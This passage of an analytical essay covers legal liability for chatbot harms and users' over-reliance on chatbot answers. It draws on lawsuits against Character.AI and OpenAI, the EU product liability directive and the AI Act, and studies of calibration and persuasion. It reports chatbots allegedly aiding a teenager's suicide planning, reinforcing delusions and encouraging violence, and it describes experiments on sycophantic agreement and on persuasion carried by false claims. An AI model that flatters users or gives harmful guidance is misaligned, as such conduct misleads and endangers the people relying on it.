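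Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries its defective product causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person still has to prove the defect. For a design defect, American courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Foreseeability matters much more in the second test. In a failure-to-warn claim, the defect is the manufacturer's failure to tell users about a risk. A manufacturer can warn only about risks it knows of or could discover, so these claims work much like negligence claims even where lawyers call them strict liability.

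Developers almost never foresee a chatbot's exact words, so many cases will depend on whether the law requires them to, or only requires them to foresee the kind of harm. Negligence law has traditionally required only the latter. For example, a builder who leaves a trench uncovered is liable to whoever falls in, even if the builder did not predict who it would be. But lawyers can still argue about how broadly to describe the kind of harm, and are doing so in American courts.

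### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dealt with this issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an order of 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and they asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only which claims could succeed if Garcia proved her allegations.

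The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for extending that rule to a company's control over its app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk. Garcia alleged that Google had refused, on safety grounds, to release an earlier chatbot by the same two founders, and that its employees had worried about users reading too much meaning into such a program's text. Conway held that, on these allegations, the defendants had a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it.

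The judge found it enough for a duty that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and she described that kind broadly. She did not ask whether anyone could have predicted the messages Sewell received. At trial, Garcia would still have had to prove carelessness and causation, and the defendants could have argued for a narrower description of the harm on those issues.

The defendants also argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or information as products. One court had refused to apply strict liability to Dungeons & Dragons game books. But Garcia also complained about design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no way for users to exclude indecent content. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like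 these rather than from the ideas it expressed.

A wrong dose is hard to place on either side of this line. The sentence containing the dose looks like information, so the parent's lawyer would have to challenge a design choice behind it, such as letting the model write a dose without looking it up in a reliable table. This seems a fair description of what went wrong, since the developer's choices made the error more likely, but a court might decide that the complaint is really about the content.

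Another defence relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from many kinds of liability. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because it was unclear whether any person had made an expressive choice when a language model produced the words. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen an answer helps developers defeat a negligence claim, but the less anyone at the company foresaw or intended the answer, the harder it is to call it the company's speech.

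Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Such a claim fails if the person did not read the warning or already knew the risk. As more people learn that chatbots make things up, developers may find it easier to defend against claims that they failed to warn of this.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). No jury decided the remaining claims. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled.

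### The suits against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan his death. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages.

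OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. PC Gamer quotes the passage from the Guardian, and Gizmodo quotes similar wording from NBC News. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

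The defence of unforeseeable use concerns what Adam did with ChatGPT, rather than whether OpenAI could foresee what ChatGPT wrote. It looks weak on the facts alleged. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and companies mostly prohibit things they expect people to try. If the system did flag Adam's messages, it detected this use as it happened. The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but also that it expected some users to talk about suicide. OpenAI may have a better case on the separate issue of whether ChatGPT caused the death.

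On 3 February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other cases in the San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431). The order was purely procedural. The lawyers who requested it allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn of its risks, and that features such as its memory, its human mannerisms and its tendency to agree with users fostered dependency. They call the outputs "unpredictable" and the design "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users", and so argue that OpenAI could foresee the kind of harm even though it could not foresee the words ChatGPT would produce.

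In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal judge Richard Seeborg touched on how narrowly a court should describe a risk. The case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate brought the federal case. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because it duplicated the state one. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he refused on 13 April 2026.

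Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. One reason he gave for his ruling was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ for self-harm and for harm to others. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes him as writing that the two issues are "not necessarily coextensive". These categories of risk are narrower than "harm to users" and much broader than the text of any message. A company can act on them, since a warning about self-harm would differ from one about violence.

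In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

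OpenAI's argument is stronger here than in *Raine* against a claim that it should have alerted somebody, because that claim depends on what it knew about one man. A claim that it should have designed ChatGPT to refuse to help plan attacks doesn't require knowledge of him in particular, because any developer can foresee that a few of its many millions of users will be violent.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that the company falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued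 in late October, alleging that OpenAI misled consumers, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

A claim about misleading marketing depends on what OpenAI told the public, so it hardly matters whether anyone could foresee a particular answer. A company that says it cannot predict what its chatbot will write also has trouble explaining why it called the chatbot reliable. Such a claim may be more useful than product liability to people who lose money, because product liability mainly concerns injury and property damage.

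These are still allegations, and none of the injury suits appears to have reached a verdict or a ruling on the merits by early December 2026. OpenAI won a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025. Developers may have fewer defences than social media companies had. Stan reports that courts in chatbot cases have rejected the use of Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

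### The European directive

European lawmakers have settled some points that American judges are deciding case by case. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

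The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules at first, but the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) treat a substantial modification as a new release. An update that changes what the chatbot does and increases the risk could therefore bring it under the new law.

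Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on the developer's servers. Liability does not depend on fault, and a developer cannot exclude it in its terms of service. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Pollard could not have recovered the cost of his missed conference under this law.

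The directive also has an exclusion for information, which could cause as much trouble as the similar American rule. According to a recital, product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Developers will compare a chatbot's answer to a page in an e-book. The comparison is poor because an e-book's text exists before anyone buys it, whereas software produces a chatbot's text as it runs, and the same recital mentions that software can cause damage "through its execution". But the directive does not settle the matter, and the first courts to hear such cases could rule either way.

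Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm the product causes, which is close to the view that Miller and colleagues took of Tay.

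A chatbot with fixed parameters does not learn in this sense, but that gives its developer only limited protection. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. Under the directive, they lose this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps that control after release.

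Courts take warnings into account because they consider how the maker presents a product. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". So a line under the chat box saying that the system can make mistakes would not be a complete defence.

Under the directive, a company that puts its own name on a chatbot, such as an airline, also counts as its manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model is liable as well if the model is a defective component, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The directive holds open-source developers less responsible than Grodzinsky and colleagues would, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable instead.

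### How an injured user would prove a defect

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be almost impossible when the developer holds all the test results, so the directive makes it easier. If the parent in the painkiller case presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its dosing tests. If the developer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.

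The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot that answers a plain question with a dose ten times too high might also count as obviously malfunctioning, but a dose 20% too high probably would not, because nobody could tell from the answer alone that anything had malfunctioned.

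Some cases are too technical for a claimant to prove even with the developer's records. The parent then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's recitals list machine learning as a reason why a case may be this hard, and add that claimants need not explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Thorough test results would be a good way to do so, which gives developers a reason to run the tests and keep the records.

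### Whether a developer could use the development-risk defence

A developer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is narrow. A developer's own failure to foresee an output is not enough, because the recitals specify that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. The relevant period includes the time the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs its own chatbot apparently has to keep up with research published after the release.

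The defence also concerns the defect, which in a chatbot is better described as a tendency to make a certain error than as a single wrong sentence. If a model gets the painkiller dose wrong in 2% of trials, as in the earlier example, testers could find the tendency by asking a few hundred questions, so the defence fails.

An error that occurs once in ten million conversations, and only after forty messages about something else, is harder to judge. The developer would say that no practical amount of testing could have found it. But the wording of the defence refers to the state of knowledge and makes no exception for expense, and researchers already know how to simulate long conversations. A strict court would therefore probably reject the defence. A more lenient one might accept that a defect is not discoverable if finding it would take hundreds of millions of tests.

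The defence should work for a type of failure that nobody had described or had the means to look for. A chatbot's gradual reinforcement of a user's delusions might once have qualified, but it hardly could now, after so many lawsuits and research papers about it. The directive also lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

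Because the defence is so narrow, developers will mostly argue that the chatbot was not defective. The public may not be entitled to expect a chatbot that never makes a mistake. If a system gets one dose wrong in ten million, and does better than the websites parents used before, a court could find it as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The developer would then not be liable for the wrong dose, even though liability does not depend on fault.

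The table applies these rules to the three painkiller cases, assuming the court treats the wrong dose as a software failure and not merely as information.

| Claim | Well-tested system | Untested system | Hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence | Probably fails, because the developer took reasonable care. | Strong, because a cheap test would have found the error. | Depends on how easily the developer could have blocked the trick. |
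| American strict liability for design | Depends on what consumers expect, or on whether a safer design was available. | Strong if looking up the dose would have prevented the error. | Depends on whether the court sees the trick as foreseeable misuse. |
| European directive | Succeeds only if the public was entitled to expect better. | Strong, and the developer's ignorance is no defence. | The hostile user's part does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also caused the harm. |

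If the parent was careless too, for instance by ignoring the dose on the packet, a European court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

### The AI Act and the dropped liability rules

Product liability applies after somebody has been hurt, while the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties meant to prevent harm, the heaviest of them for high-risk systems. Many of those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus delayed them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, says the package thins the Act and delays a core part of it.

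The delay affects injured people as well as regulators. Under the product liability directive, a claimant can rely on a presumption by showing that the product broke a mandatory safety rule, but only if that rule already applies. The duty to correct or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules is also delayed. The effect may be small for a general chatbot, because much of what people use it for is not on the Act's high-risk list.

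The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. If a system talks to people, its developer must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. The first duty addresses one of Garcia's complaints, that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people. It would not have helped Pollard, who knew he was asking a chatbot. Article 50 does not require developers to tell users how often the answers are wrong.

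In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, including some that the product liability directive does not cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

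The product liability directive already treats software much like van Sparrentak's charger, at least when somebody is injured. But the AI Act cannot replace liability law, because a fine on a company does not compensate the person it harmed. A new law would most help people whose losses fall outside the directive, such as someone who misses a flight or loses savings after a wrong answer.

### Whether developers should pay without fault

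The European directive's recitals describe strict liability as the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technological production. That is too strong, since public insurance could also spread the cost. But strict liability has a practical advantage over negligence. To prove negligence, a user has to show which precaution the developer skipped and what it would have achieved, and the developer knows far more about both.

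Under the Hand formula, a developer that runs the $2 million of tests has done its duty, and users bear the cost of any remaining injuries. Under strict liability, the developer pays for injuries from any remaining defects, so it also has to consider whether the chatbot should answer these questions at all. A court in a negligence case would find that hard to judge, but the developer can work it out from its own figures.

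If one in ten million of the illustrative 40 million conversations a day ended in an injury costing an average of €20,000, a strictly liable developer would owe €80,000 a day for four injuries. That is a fifth of a cent per conversation, which the developer could easily pay. If the rate were one in 100,000, the bill would be €8 million a day, or 20 cents per conversation, and the developer would have a strong reason to fix the system or restrict it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that strict liability would be most expensive for the systems that do the most harm.

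*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also that early wins like Garcia's may come to nothing. Business leaders and lawyers at a Brussels meeting in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national versions of the directive could increase the risk of litigation, according to Faegre Drinker. There have been no verdicts yet, so nobody knows what the claims will cost, and a developer could spend a great deal on its defense even if it wins most of its cases.

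A better objection is that developers would pay for the harm their systems do but receive little for the harm they prevent. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers send ten people to hospital in time for every one they injure. The developer has to compensate the injured person and perhaps earns a monthly subscription from each of the other ten, so it has a reason to stop answering medical questions. This worry is more serious for chatbots than for phone chargers, because a company can make its chatbot refuse a subject at almost no cost.

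The requirement of a defect partly answers this objection. If courts compare the whole system's failure rate with what users could reasonably expect, a developer whose chatbot does far more good than harm has a decent defence, but the objection succeeds if they treat each harmful sentence as proof of a defect. The first approach also suits these systems better, because developers can measure and reduce an error rate but cannot check every answer. On balance, there is a good case for strict liability for physical injuries on those terms. The case is weaker for financial losses, which are much more common and harder to trace to one answer.

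Whatever the form of liability, an injured user can collect only what the company is able to pay. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI is now bankrupt. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but does not require them to. Requiring developers to carry insurance before they release a system would more reliably ensure that injured users get paid.

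## The authority users give to a system's answers

In the painkiller case, a court can make the developer pay the hospital bill only after the parent has given the wrong dose, but a wrong answer injures nobody until someone acts on it. Suppose 100,000 parents a month ask a chatbot for a child's dose, and 2% of the answers are wrong. If 80% of parents follow the answer without checking, and the rest check and catch any mistake, 1,600 children get the wrong dose. If only 40% follow it unchecked, the number falls to 800. Halving the share of parents who act unchecked therefore prevents as much harm as halving the error rate, and it doesn't require the developer to know which answers are wrong.

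### What authority is

Authority is the weight a user gives an answer because of its source, instead of checking it or judging for themselves. Trust is a favourable belief about the source. A parent who asks a chatbot for a child's dose of medicine may think it is usually right and still read the packet. That parent trusts the chatbot but gives it little authority over the dose. Reliance means acting on the answer, whatever the user believes about its source. A parent who has lost the packet at three in the morning may rely on an answer they half doubt. Persuasion works through the content, so a clear explanation of how doses depend on weight could convince the parent even if it came on an unsigned note.

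The standard philosophical account of authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". On his account, an authority's order replaces a person's other reasons rather than adding to them. People normally have good grounds to accept this if they would act better by following the authority than by working things out themselves.

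Linda Zagzebski extends the account from orders to beliefs, as McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*. If someone conscientiously trusts another person's way of reaching a belief more than their own, that person's belief gives them a reason that replaces the reasons they had. Say the parent remembers the dose as 5 ml and the chatbot answers 10 ml. The parent treats the answer as evidence if they weigh it against the memory, and as an authority if they disregard the memory and accept the answer.

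McMyler objects that believing something cannot be an exercise of authority. Authority requires an act, such as telling somebody something, that people generally perform only when they want to give others the kind of reason authority provides. A chatbot produces statements addressed to the user, but it is doubtful that it wants anything. Philosophers disagree about whether AI qualifies as an authority. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Hauswald argues that it can be one in a functional sense, because the differences in knowledge and the deference resemble those between people and human authorities. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini allow AI only weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*.

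The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most political philosophers separate rightful authority from de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them think it is entitled to obedience. A chatbot has de facto authority over any user who defers to it, and whether that authority is also rightful makes little difference to a user who is injured.

### How to measure excess authority

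Users give a system too much authority when they are more confident in its answers than its accuracy warrants. The simplest measure is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

If users are 80% confident on average and 65% of the answers are right, the gap is 15 points. A negative gap means users believe the system too little.

The gap can be zero even when users have no idea which answers are wrong. Someone who gives every answer a 65% chance of being right has a perfect average but doesn't know which third to check. So researchers also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a user is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a user gives two right answers 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones 80% and 60%. That makes four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one scores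 higher in three of them, so discrimination is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. (The calibration gap in this example is 25 points.)

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge whether a language model's answers are right. In the main experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

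People's discrimination was about 0.6 for all three models, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the software held useful information about its likely errors that readers could not get from the prose. On the exam questions people were also generally overconfident. With GPT-3.5, their confidence missed the true accuracy by about 29 points on average, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for something slightly different, the amount by which people's calibration is worse than the model's own.)

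These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Today's models would do much better, which would probably shrink the gap, but higher accuracy does not by itself help anyone spot the remaining errors.

### What raises authority

Steyvers and colleagues ran a second experiment with 179 people to test what makes an answer believable. They varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People believed the surer answers more, which would be sensible if the tone matched the model's reliability. They also believed answers more when the explanations were longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this measure, called discrimination, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57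 when the model gave only its answer and a few words about how sure it was.

Developers may have accidentally trained models to give explanations that are too convincing. People who rate sample answers tend to prefer long, detailed ones, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on these ratings has this effect.

Fluent prose has a similar effect. Clarke reports that the quality of ChatGPT's writing startled its first users and encouraged them to treat its content as authoritative and even true. In *Deceptive AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi (2023) argue that fluent answers lead people to attribute human abilities to the software and therefore trust it. The format adds to this, because a search engine returns a list of sources that may disagree, while a chatbot usually returns one reply. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that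 a single reply looks like an objective answer and hides the alternatives, and that the cooperative form of a chat makes it less obvious to users that they could dispute the reply. These arguments are plausible, but they are not experimental results.

A human-like persona seems to matter less than people often assume. It can make users feel understood. Ghosh and colleagues recall that users of ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program that imitated a therapist, felt that it empathised with them even though they knew what it was. But when Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 804 people advice in either a warm or a machine-like style, the style did not significantly affect how much the advice changed their judgments. The evidence on personal tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*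 (2026) cites one study in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

Agreement with the user has a clearer effect. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the person's behaviour. People whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many participants called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair".

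People may dislike flattery when they notice it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot that changed its position to suit the user gained trust if its manner was neutral but lost trust if it also paid compliments. Agreement without compliments may therefore be a bigger problem than gushing praise, because users have less reason to suspect it.

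*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives the best reason not to exaggerate the danger. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Some consulted a chatbot and others did not. The chatbot produced 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the chatbot ended up closer together than those who did not, and their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved slightly. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to move people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more flattering, users found it less useful.

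This result is compatible with Cheng's, because Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no group without a chatbot. A chatbot's tendency to agree can therefore make its advice worse than it should be and still leave users better off than with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and discount it. Discounting helps with a bias users know about, but not with an invented visa rule, because users cannot tell from the answer which way it is wrong.

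The maker's brand and advertising probably raise authority too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Zhan and colleagues name exaggerated marketing as one source of misplaced trust, and the attorneys general suing OpenAI also complain about it. Some users already think highly of AI before they use a system. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites research by Kapania and colleagues in India, where users often treated AI judgments as correct and safe regardless of the stakes.

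A developer controls most of the causes of this authority. Through training and standing instructions, it decides how sure the system sounds, how long its answers are, how readily it agrees and whether it has a persona. It also approves its own advertising. It cannot make the system much less fluent without making the product worse, and it does not control what the press writes about AI. When a hospital or airline puts its name on a chatbot, its reputation gives users another reason to trust the answers, so the deployer shares responsibility for the chatbot's authority.

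### Persuasion without authority

Even if a developer could stop people from trusting answers because of their source, people might still believe wrong answers because of their content. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader. They were not told which, so any authority that people give to AI as such should have played little part.

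In the first experiment, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues, measured on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them about 13 points more. In the last experiment, compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

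Much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

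The researchers had told these systems to persuade, which developers do not normally do when a user asks about a visa. But ordinary chatbot answers are also often long and full of specific claims, so they probably have some of the same effect. The effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but that would not help the parent, who gives the dose the same evening.

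Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people identical replies, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. People trusted the replies less when they were labelled as AI-written, but the flattery in them was just as influential. A developer that wants to know how much its system's answers influence users therefore has to measure what they go on to believe and do, because a survey of their trust cannot show this.

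### When the system is more accurate than the user

If a system really is more accurate than its user, deferring to it may be the right policy. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects by second-guessing it, and *f* the share of its right answers that the user spoils. Second-guessing improves the results only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

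To do better than deferring to a system that is right 65% of the time, a user has to correct its errors at nearly twice the rate at which they spoil its right answers. If the system is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19 to 1. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues fell short even with the weaker models. On the exam questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so by Raz's test they would have done better to defer.

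But a user can also check an answer against a better source, which is usually worth doing when a mistake would be serious. Checking the dose on a medicine's packet will correct nearly every wrong answer and rarely introduce an error. Even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time, it is worth spending a minute to remove a 1% chance of giving a child the wrong dose, though not to check a film recommendation.

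Deferring to a system also makes sense only on subjects where it is accurate. A chatbot could answer 95% of everyday questions correctly and 60% of questions about unusual visas, and sound the same on both. Clarke observes that users who got believable answers to simple requests then assumed that answers to harder ones were reliable too. Pollard may well have received good answers for years before he asked about his visa.

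The user often knows things that the system does not, such as that a child had a dose of medicine an hour ago. If the system's answer replaces all the user's own reasons, as in Zagzebski's account, the user disregards that knowledge. McMyler doubts that reasons for belief can exclude other reasons like this. A better policy is to give an accurate system's answer a lot of weight but still let a fact like the earlier dose overrule it.

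Greater accuracy can increase the harm if it makes users careless. Suppose a system gives wrong answers 4% of the time and 40% of users act without checking, so that 1.6% of users act on an error. If the error rate falls to 2% but 90% of users act without checking, that share rises to 1.8%. These numbers are invented, but the worry has some support. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

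A developer should try to help users trust its system on each subject in proportion to its accuracy on that subject. If users believed the system as little as possible, they would lose the benefit of its right answers. They cannot judge its accuracy alone, because they see only the prose, but the developer can test how often the system is right about visas, drug doses or tax.

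## Lowering that authority: warnings, stated doubt and design

A developer's test results put it in a position to correct what users believe about its system, and there is a fairly simple argument that it must:

1. However carefully a developer tests, some wrong answers will remain, and it will not know which.
2. Users cannot pick out the wrong answers either, and they believe enough of them to get hurt.
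3. The developer helped to create that belief through its choices about tone, length, agreement and advertising.
4. Anyone who helps to create a mistaken belief that other people are likely to act on, and who can correct it at modest cost, owes them a correction.

The developer therefore owes its users a correction.

The fourth premise is an ordinary moral principle. A shop that learns that one in fifty of its kitchen scales reads wrongly should tell everyone who bought one, even though it doesn't know which customers have a faulty one. Similarly, a developer's inability to foresee particular answers may excuse it for not fixing them, but not for keeping quiet about the risk.

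The second and third premises are factual claims that will not hold for every system. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were overconfident in models that are now old. If users trusted a newer system too little, the same argument would require its developer to raise their confidence. A developer that kept its system's answers short and plain and did not advertise would have done less to create any false belief, though it would still have test results that its users lack.

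The argument also limits what the correction should be. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98% of everyday questions but only 60% of questions about unusual visas, and receives nine everyday questions for every visa question. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%. A user who is 95% confident in every answer is about right on average, but 35 points too confident about visas. If a stern general warning lowers the user's confidence in every answer to 80%, the user is still 20 points too confident about visas and now 18 points too doubtful about everything else.

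So the developer owes users help in matching their confidence to the system's accuracy. The argument does not support lowering that confidence everywhere, because the user's confidence in the everyday answers was not mistaken. A general warning makes sense as a stopgap when a developer has just released or updated a system and has not yet measured its accuracy by subject.

Even users with accurate beliefs about the system should check an answer when a mistake would be serious, so a useful warning for these cases names what to check and where to check it.

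### Standing notices and warnings inside the answer

The cheapest method is a standing notice, such as a line under the chat box saying that the system can make mistakes. It is meant to make users check important answers. Its weakness follows from the rule for updating on evidence:

odds that an answer is wrong, given a warning = odds before × (share of wrong answers with a warning ÷ share of right answers with a warning)

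A standing notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it does not change the odds that a particular answer is right. It can inform someone who does not know that chatbots invent things, such as the lawyer Steven Schwartz in 2023. Once people know this, the notice cannot help them decide which answers to check.

A warning that appears only on doubtful answers can show users which answers to check. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and the developer can put warnings on 70% of the wrong answers, but 10% of the right ones get them too. Warnings then appear on 13% of answers, and 27% of those answers are wrong, compared with under 2% of the rest. A user who checks only the answers with warnings checks about an eighth of all answers and catches 70% of the errors. These rates are invented, but a developer can measure the real ones for its own system.

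A notice that lowers users' trust may not change what they do. Cheng and colleagues found that labeling a reply as AI-written reduced trust in it but not its influence. An explicit warning about errors might work better.

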